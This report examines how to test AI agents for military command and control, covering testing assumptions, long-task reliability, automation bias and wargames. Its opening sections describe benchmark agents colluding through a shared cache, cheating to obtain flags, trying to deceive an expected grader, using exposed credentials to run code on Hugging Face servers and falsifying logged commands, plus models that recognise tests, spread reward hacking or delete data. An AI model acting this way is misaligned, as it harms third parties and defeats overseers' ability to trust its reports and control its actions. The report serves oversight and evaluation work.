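In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the fullest outside account of what happened, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days, where they studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

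ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave messages in the cache of a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents went on to send more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI had not set up a grader to read the agents' transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. But the agents expected one because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they spent days trying to deceive it.

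Some agents looked for clues about the grader on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 10 July an agent found working credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week after it occurred.

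About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public. A defence buyer therefore can't dismiss the incident as a fault in a prototype. OpenAI had turned off Sol's filters against harmful hacking for the test, and METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. A military that turns off such filters to allow its own cyber operations would lose the same protection.

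The agents also interfered with the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. All the cases METR found were small trials of the technique, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The Pentagon's traceability principle depends on accurate logs, so a military force would need to store its logs where the agents cannot alter them.

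Testing agents one at a time could miss this kind of cooperation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied it in 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of agents cheated too, and 34% did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a system such as the Pentagon's Agent Network, blocking a bad action may therefore not stop other agents from copying it if they can still read about it.

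The evidence on detection is more encouraging. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, but in none of them did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 25, though someone has to be doing that monitoring, as OpenAI's week of ignorance shows.

### A model that OpenAI withheld

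After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. OpenAI says it used the time to improve isolation and monitoring and to strengthen its alignment training and thresholds. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

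A failed test that delays a product is more convincing than a pass, because the company has a commercial reason to report a pass. The delay also protected military customers, since the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models starts only when a company releases one. But OpenAI set the standard for its own purposes, so a defence buyer would need to know the threshold, the number of runs and the kinds of deception tested before relying on the same process for an agent that handles intelligence.

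OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI may have corrected the earlier model's faults, but a model that had become better at noticing tests could get the same score.

### When a model recognises a test

Test scenarios often contain clues, such as a conveniently unlocked file or a company with no history. A model that has learned to notice these clues may behave well only when it appears to be under test. Models can identify some tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them.

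A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test runs and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 clean runs, only about 300 then provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its rate of misconduct in such conditions is about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99% of the runs, the bound is about 1 in 10. Testers seldom know what share of runs a model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

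Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access, meaning access to a model's internals as well as its answers. Evaluators could then read the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. With access to its parameters, they could also look for an internal pattern that accompanies recognition, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. However, suppressing the pattern may disturb other behaviour or may not remove the recognition completely.

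Some evaluators are now getting more access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started doing this with a METR team. This arrangement is too recent to show much about how well it works.

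In the July investigation, written reasoning let METR establish that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, which the record of the intrusion alone might not have revealed. The agents tried to falsify their recorded actions but apparently not their reasoning, though that could change if models learn that graders read it. Because there was more text than people could read, METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol made errors, and METR could not rule out that it had been deceptive. The investigators were also explaining an attack they already knew about, so their work is not evidence that anyone can do the harder task of predicting one from a model's internals.

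A ministry doesn't need the developer's permission to get the parameters of a model that anyone can download. The four such models in Gray Swan's test cheated in at least 16.6% of runs, so a ministry that chooses one because it is easier to inspect could end up with a model that behaves worse.

### Artificial tests and military tasks

Sceptics can object that such tests are contrived. Khlaaf and Myers West regard a model's pursuit of its own aims as too speculative for safety engineering, and the design of some tests lends sceptics support. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test for unauthorised attacks in which language models simulated the entire setting. GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, but no real computer was at risk and AISI had turned off the model's filters. ExploitGym was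 also artificial. Many of its hacking tasks were impossible, and METR found that these drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat.

The July incident partly answers this objection. The exercise was artificial, but the stolen credentials and the servers were real. The agents also knew they were in a benchmark, which led them to cheat instead of behaving well. The problem extended beyond one company. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and Meta found similar escapes from test environments.

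Impossible tasks can also arise in war. For example, a commander may order an agent to find a missile launcher that has already left the area. An honest agent would report that it found nothing, but one trained to produce a result might present a doubtful image as a sighting.

The sceptics have a stronger case about the numbers, because nearly all these results come from hacking, coding and office tasks. Gray Swan's 0.8% therefore does not predict how often GPT-6.2 Astra would mislead a logistics officer. The rate could be lower, because convoy planning may offer few shortcuts, or higher, because missing data and urgent orders are normal in war. A ministry could measure it by giving the convoy planner invented orders, some of them impossible to carry out, and counting how often it reports a route that it has not checked.

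## A review of testing methods for AI agents in command and control

A cheating rate measured with invented convoy orders is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in a headquarters as it did in the test. The August 2026 review by Richard and colleagues examines when testers can rely on that. It concludes that established test methods rest on eight assumptions about the system under test, and that AI agents weaken all eight.

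### Command and control and the Agent Network

Command and control is the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Command means setting the intent and the starting conditions, and control means changing those conditions as events unfold. A general exercises command by ordering a brigade to hold a bridge until Friday, and a staff officer exercises control by sending the brigade extra engineers after a flood. An AI agent can take over some of this work without anyone deciding that it should. An agent that chooses which reports to search, for example, influences what the general knows before giving the next order.

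The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. It is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" under Hegseth's AI strategy, and the Pentagon's AI office runs it with the American commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project builds on work by Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven Smart System, and by Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating AI. The agents are meant to give commanders options "within seconds".

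According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The announcement does not specify any tests, an acceptable error rate or who will evaluate the system. The senior review of autonomous weapons probably does not apply, since Agent Network only recommends targets.

Testers may also have many other agents to examine. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an unnamed intelligence security official from outside the programme, who said many Pentagon offices are beginning to deploy agents. The official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents, but said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

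### How the review worked

Richard and most of the other authors wrote the review in a research programme at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that works on AI governance. They screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO defence bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted an activity as a practice only if a document described it in enough detail to identify what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion.

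The review sorted the practices by eight dimensions: performance on the task, technical performance such as speed and cost, robustness, consistency of behaviour, differences between groups or settings, security, safety and teamwork between people and machines. It also sorted them by three stages of a system's life: tests of components, tests of the integrated system and monitoring after deployment. It drew on about a dozen interviews with people from military testing, defence procurement, frontier AI evaluation and military AI policy to help interpret the documents.

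For each method, Richard and colleagues identified the underlying assumptions about the system under test. They included an assumption only if a description of the method stated or directly implied it. They then compared the assumptions with seven properties of agents, including persistent memory, freedom to choose sources and delegation to other agents.

### Sound claims, sound evidence and a broken argument

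According to the review, the main weakness of agent testing is the argument that connects an assurance case's evidence to its claims. Suppose a team claims that an agent gives a seriously wrong answer to fewer than 1 in 100 questions about enemy units near a bridge. The team asks 299 independent questions and finds no serious errors. The claim is precise, and the sample is large enough for 95% confidence.

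A month after fielding, the agent has access to a new drone feed, a memory full of its earlier conclusions and a second agent that handles maps. The test reports are still accurate about the system that was tested, but that is no longer the system in use. An auditor who checks only that the claim and the evidence exist would approve the assurance case anyway. The eight assumptions are reasons to believe that test results apply in the field, and they fall into four clusters.

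The first cluster, specifiability, contains three assumptions: testers can describe the relevant behaviour in advance, they can specify the inputs, and they know every tool and database the system connects to. These assumptions let testers divide possible behaviour into classes and try one example from each. In one of the review's scenarios, an agent that allocates forces across a theatre proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and try only the harmless one.

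An agent's inputs are hard to specify because it chooses many of them. If a tester changes the weather in an exercise, the agent may search different sources, and the tester can't easily tell whether the weather or the new sources changed the answer. The agent can also gain connections after certification, when a unit adds a tool or an ally joins the network.

Stability also covers three assumptions: repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system, and the system's objective stays fixed. One hypothetical example in the review is an agent that maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships and aircraft from one watch to the next. Each new officer inherits the agent's observations and inferences with nothing to tell them apart. A guess on Monday that a radar contact is a fishing boat could look like a confirmed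 sighting by Thursday. No rule requires a new test, because the software version has not changed. The navy could freeze the agent's memory to preserve the tested configuration, but it would then lose the continuity between watches that made the agent useful.

Changes in an agent's objective are also hard to detect from its output. An agent may move a bridge down its list of priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output can be the same in both cases.

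The third cluster, composability, consists of one assumption, that tests of a system's parts reliably show how the whole will behave. In the review's scenario, a planning system gives supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three separate agents. Each returns a plan that is sound by itself, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Staff officers might once have found the conflict by talking to one another, but those conversations have been replaced by an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the tasks and combines the results. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with under 3% from either model alone. The experiment shows that a combination can be unsafe even when its parts are safe, but the 43% figure does not predict how often a headquarters system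 would fail, because the attacker chose that combination deliberately.

Supervisability is the assumption that an operator can prevent unacceptable behaviour, which requires an accurate understanding of the system as well as the authority and time to intervene. The force-allocation agent makes new recommendations whenever a unit's status changes, so officers have the least time for each one when the fighting is heaviest. A high approval rate might mean that the agent's recommendations are good or that the officers have stopped checking them. The review recommends recording when and why officers reject a recommendation.

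### A task of fifty steps

A small error rate matters much more in long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to produce a list of options, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Raising it to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

In real runs, each step starts from the results of earlier ones, so the steps are not independent. An agent that misidentifies a bridge in step 4 will probably search for the wrong roads in step 5. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using human labels on the steps of agents' runs. In software engineering tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer-use tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

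Dependence between steps can raise the chance of a perfect run. Suppose 1% of steps are wrong on average, but 40% of wrong steps are immediately followed by another. About 73% of 50-step runs would then contain no mistakes, compared with 61% if errors were independent, because the mistakes would be concentrated in fewer runs. Those flawed runs would average 1.9 mistakes each instead of 1.3. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly reports that outcomes tend to be either fine or catastrophically off course. It treats independent errors as a useful starting model that experiments have not confirmed.

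Measurements on longer tasks are mixed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten models with downloadable parameters and concluded that reliability falls faster than the independent-steps formula predicts. Two of the weaker models fell below the prediction. But if long tasks have about four times as many steps as short ones, as the paper assumes in one of its calculations, three of the four strongest models exceeded it. DeepSeek V3, for instance, succeeded on 92.9% of short tasks, which implies about 74% on long ones, but it achieved 84.8%. A tester therefore can't calculate an agent's reliability on a long task from its score on short ones, or know in advance whether the formula will overestimate or underestimate it.

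Agents can also fail in different ways on longer tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) analysed more than 3,100 runs and found that bad planning and forgotten information became major causes of failure as tasks grew longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that in roughly 20% to 48% of failed runs on three benchmarks, the agent repeated or built on its own errors, though deciding which steps count as errors is partly a matter of judgement. A test made up of short tasks could miss these failures.

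### Narrower claims that testers could support

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims from the first three clusters and look for methods of testing agents that could support each one.

| What testers would claim | Possible method | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mission envelope: the agent is dependable in one stated role and setting | Sample scenarios from the stated conditions | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
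| Correct course of action: testers can recognise a bad plan behind a good answer | Review the log step by step | People are slow and AI judges unreliable |
| Executable constraints: software checks serious actions before they happen | Enforce formal rules when the agent calls a tool | Broad goals do not translate into rules |
| Discrimination: testers can separate a real change from random variation | Repeat runs and monitor behaviour in service | Averages can hide instability |
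| Diagnosis: testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Replay recorded runs; alter one item in memory | Logs show what the agent used, not what changed its behaviour |
| Correction: a correction reaches every place that depends on the false information | Trace summaries and copies back to their source | Harm may occur before the last copy changes |
| Composition: evidence about the parts also holds for the whole | Test and red-team the whole group of agents | Each added agent multiplies the combinations |
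| Interfaces: testers can observe what passes between agents | Distort messages and watch the effects | Agents exchange free text without a fixed format |
| Attribution and propagation: testers can trace a failure and see how it spreads | Plant known faults | A false message can look perfectly normal |
| Emergence: testers can detect new abilities or goals in the group | Monitor how the agents interact | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

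The mission envelope is an operational design domain for an agent. A team would replace "the agent supports command decisions" with, say, "the agent lists enemy ground units within 50 kilometres of a named bridge, using four approved sources, for an officer who checks each entry". Military testers could sample scenarios from the envelope, as developers of self-driving cars do. But an enemy has good reason to create conditions outside it, so the team would also need evidence that the agent recognises such conditions and stops.

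Judging the whole course of action means examining how the agent reached its answer. An agent might correctly report that the bridge is clear after opening only last week's images, and a test that scored only the answer would pass it. Such a test would also miss any damage the agent did along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that completed its task but deleted the only copy of a long experiment to free disk space. They found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible.

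Testers can write some checks as rules about the agent's log. One rule might require the agent to open the newest image of a location before reporting it clear. Such a rule works however the agent words its answer. For less clear-cut questions, testers often ask another language model to judge the log. The review cites research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that reasoning could exploit this. The review therefore considers AI judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

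Results from Rahman and colleagues support that caution. The best of six frontier models found the first mistake in only 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. But a much smaller model trained for the job did better than the frontier models, so training may be part of the problem. Using the small model to choose among several attempts at the same task raised agents' success rate on a benchmark of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

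Software constraints do not depend on the agent's judgement, because a separate program compares each proposed action with a list of rules and blocks any that break them before they reach the agent's tools. The rules might stop an agent from sending orders to a unit without an officer's approval or from deleting original intelligence reports. Engineers can check the rules formally before deployment, so each action then needs only a quick comparison. This method works only for instructions that can be written as precise rules, such as "send nothing outside this network", and not for those like "support the commander's intent". It also covers only the routes that pass through the checking program, which is a serious limitation because the agents in OpenAI's July test found an unplanned route through a software cache.

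To measure variation between runs, a team gives the agent the same task many times, holding the model, settings, tools and starting memory constant. The spread of results is a baseline for later comparison. Without it, testers may mistake noise for progress. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

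Testers should report an agent's results task by task, because an average success rate does not show a commander which tasks the agent handles dependably. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer-service tasks in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts on 25% of tasks. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, the model would have passed all eight on only about 2% of tasks. It apparently handled some tasks dependably and others badly.

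### Evidence with an expiry date

Even a careful baseline describes the agent only as it was before fielding. Some of the evidence that Richard and colleagues want can come only from the agent in service, with its real sources and growing memory. The official who fields the agent therefore has to keep deciding whether to leave it in use. Instead of giving open-ended approval, the official could set conditions under which the evidence expires and name the person who must act when it does. For the agent that answers questions about the bridge, the evidence might expire after 60 days, or when the agent gets a new model version, gets a new data source or behaves outside the measured baseline.

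The review suggests detecting gradual change by keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when approved, and regularly giving the copy and the fielded agent the same sample of live requests. If their answers drift apart, the fielded agent's memory may have altered its behaviour. Somebody still has to examine the answers, because the difference could be an improvement that comes from what the fielded agent has learned about the area. The comparison needs a fixed reference because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline.

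Testers also need to know whether an agent can stop relying on information that turns out to be false. Suppose intelligence officers discover that a report of tanks near a bridge was false. Deleting the report may leave behind a summary based on it, a copy in another agent's memory and a plan that relies on the summary. Testers could plant a false report, retract it, and measure how long its effects last. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as open problems such questions about how an agent's memory and files drift over time.

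Other industries already manage products that change in use. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the makers of medical devices get advance approval for a limited range of later changes. The review proposes similar plans for agents, in which certain events would trigger a new approval, as in aviation and nuclear power. But it does not specify how much change should lead to a new test, a return to an earlier version or withdrawal. Without that threshold, an official under pressure could judge each change too small to require any of these steps.

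Frequent renewal would also take a lot of assessors' time. If judging each of 299 runs takes an hour, a single assessor would need more than 37 eight-hour days to finish one round, and would miss the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models. A force would need more assessors, better automated judges or fewer claims to renew.

### How much weight the review can bear

Richard and colleagues usefully set out possible failures, but they did not test a fielded system. They mostly inferred how agents strain existing testing methods by comparing descriptions of those methods with the properties of agents. Many of the remedies come from recent preprints and are untested in command and control. Secret programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Richard and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not judge whether any particular system, including Agent Network, is adequately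 tested.

Readers cannot easily check the central analysis either, because the dataset of 240 practices is available only on request. Another team might have extracted different practices or reduced them to six assumptions instead of eight. The authors also chose their interviewees through personal contacts, so the interviewees were more likely to share their concerns. This is a smaller weakness than the limited access to the dataset, because the interviews mainly qualified findings from the documents.

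The amount of independent evidence differs from one assumption to another. Rahman and colleagues' measurements are direct evidence against treating the steps of a run as independent, though they come from software and computer tasks. The experiment with two combined models is evidence against composability. The Pentagon left generative AI out of its operational test manual, which also supports the review's overall account, though the test methods that NSPM-11 ordered could fill part of the gap.

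Human staffs arguably break the same assumptions, because officers remember past events, choose their sources and change priorities. Instead of certifying officers with 299 trials, armies train them, limit their authority and watch their work, much as the review recommends for agents. This comparison is a good argument against demanding complete predictability from agents, but a weaker one for trusting them as much as officers, because agents that share a model can share its mistakes. The review suggests buying from several suppliers to reduce this risk.

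The most important omission for Agent Network is supervisability, because the Pentagon's main safeguard is that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Richard and colleagues identify supervisability as an assumption but derive no claims from it and assess no methods for testing it. They explain that this would require experiments with people, which were outside the test practice they reviewed, and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour for judging whether operators trust it too much or too little.

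## Experiments on human oversight and on AI in simulated crises

The Pentagon relies on commanders to supervise Agent Network. Many philosophers, lawyers and soldiers would go further and require a human decision about each use of force, even if software made fewer mistakes than people. They cite responsibility, dignity and the kind of judgement that the laws of war require. Experiments can help establish whether a person's presence meets these concerns.

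### Why a person should decide

The philosopher Robert Sparrow set out the best-known argument about responsibility for autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that an army can fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes make its own choices, and the commander who sent it neither ordered nor foresaw this attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be blamed, so using such a weapon is wrong. He compares it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for others to control but cannot bear full responsibility.

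Critics reply that a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is to blame for taking the risk, like a driver who sets off with faulty brakes. A state can also name a responsible person in advance, as Australia does with its Accountable Officer. This ensures that somebody answers for the weapon, but that person may not deserve the blame. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* of an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility diverge. The gap is small for simple weapons. An officer who sends the radar-hunting munition to a chosen patch of desert for an hour can foresee fairly well what it will attack. An agent that picks its own sources and makes its own plans is closer to the machine Sparrow had in mind.

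Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this argument from dignity, even an accurate strike on a lawful target wrongs the victim if nobody weighed the decision to kill. One difficulty is that a gunner who shells a trench does not consider the individuals in it either. Defenders answer that the gunner still decided to fire on the people in that trench.

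The laws of war also call for judgements that are hard to write down as rules. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and no formula defines "excessive". Ramos (2026) writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea but cannot replace people in close combat.

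His own experience shows the limits of human judgement. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, and Sparrow's argument requires somebody who can take responsibility in this way.

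### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait for better evidence about its target. Arkin cited an American army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Zampaglione and colleagues point out that drone pilots, though far from the battlefield, also suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and cause errors.

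Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against coded legal rules and block any that broke them. Critics answer that such a program would have to recognise surrender and weigh civilian lives against military advantage, judgements that nobody knows how to code. It would also depend on the information it received, so a classifier that labelled an ambulance as a tank could lead it to approve an unlawful attack. Emotions can prevent crimes as well as cause them. Soldiers sometimes spare people out of pity or refuse a criminal order that a machine might carry out.

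Testing Arkin's claim about what future machines could do would require comparing machines and soldiers in the same situations. Even if the machines did better, that would not answer Sparrow's and Heyns's objections, which do not depend on error rates. Nor would it mean that the machine should act alone. Ramos thinks that a system that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009, while he still made the decision.

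### Human control and human judgement

Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons usually demand "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Control concerns a person's power over a weapon and its attacks, while judgment concerns the decision to use force, which a commander can make well before the weapon finds a target.

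A commander who uses the radar-hunting munition after studying the desert it will fly over, checking for civilian radars and setting a time limit has exercised judgement. But if nobody can then see what the munition is about to hit or call it off, many campaigners would say that nobody has meaningful control. Conversely, an operator with a live video feed, a stop button and four seconds for each target formally has control but has little chance to use judgement.

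In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly, using two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and at least one person in the chain of design and use must understand both the system and their own responsibility for what it does. A stop button alone meets neither condition. Because this definition doesn't require a person to approve each shot, it is closer to the American phrase than the slogans make it seem.

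Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that labels such as "human in the loop" are a poor guide to what a system does. A munition may switch between attacks a person authorises and attacks it carries out alone, and an advisory program can influence a lethal decision without executing it. The researchers would apply stricter oversight to any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions about lethal force, whether or not a person is in the loop. Psychologists have tested the assumption behind both official phrases that the person in the loop makes up their own mind.

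### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed, as did a habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

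*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. The researchers surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, seeing each for 10 or 7 seconds with parts of the image hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

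Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge corrects this. The main measure does not fully support that conclusion, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had classified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so it may be sensible for them to take advice from a tested system.

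Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. This time they counted errors, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
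| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% make people look more careful than they were, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, including practice scores, age and sex. By that measure, cadets still made fewer than half as many errors as civilians. Both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, so training analysts only to distrust AI might make their decisions worse.

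An 8.3% error rate can still be serious when targets are rare. The improved classifier described earlier flagged 95 valid targets and 999 other objects in a populated district. If analysts accepted wrong flags at the cadets' predicted rate, they would approve about 83 of the 999, nearly as many as the 95 valid targets. The two tasks are too different for this to be a forecast, but the calculation illustrates how a conscientious reviewer can still approve many wrong targets.

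### What reduces automation bias

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training helped the cadets, but their comparison cannot establish this. The cadets were volunteers at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets knew more about AI on average, but once the researchers accounted for group membership, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Selection, motivation or general military training could explain the gap between the groups just as well as lessons about AI.

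Skill at the underlying task probably reduces reliance on AI advice. In the nine-country survey, people who had classified every practice aircraft wrongly later changed their answer in response to AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Easier conditions also reduce reliance, since rounds with less time and more of the aircraft hidden raised the rate of switching by three to four percentage points. An army could therefore reduce its dependence on the drone-image classifier by teaching analysts to recognise vehicles without it and by limiting how many flags each must review in an hour.

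Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having finished extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the labels were assigned at random, so an adviser labelled as tested was no more likely to be right. Relying on such a label is reasonable when the test results apply to the situation, but dangerous when they may not, such as when a classifier that passed its tests in summer is used in snow.

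Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found more automation bias when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better classifier may therefore make fewer errors but leave its users less able to catch them. One possible remedy is to plant known incorrect flags in exercises, so that analysts regularly see the system fail and their commander can measure how many failures they miss.

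None of this helps if the organisation undermines it. A standing order to treat every high-confidence flag as correct would produce the same errors as automation bias, even if analysts were careful. Zampaglione and colleagues describe how autonomous weapons can create a "moral buffer" between people and the consequences of their decisions. An analyst who feels less responsible for a strike may check it less carefully.

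### Early wargames with language models

The quality of the AI's advice matters as much as how carefully a person considers it. Researchers know the right answer when the advice is about aircraft, but there usually isn't one in an international crisis, so they have used wargames to study what language models tend to recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers ran 150 simulations, ten for each model in each of three scenarios, and scored the actions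 from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

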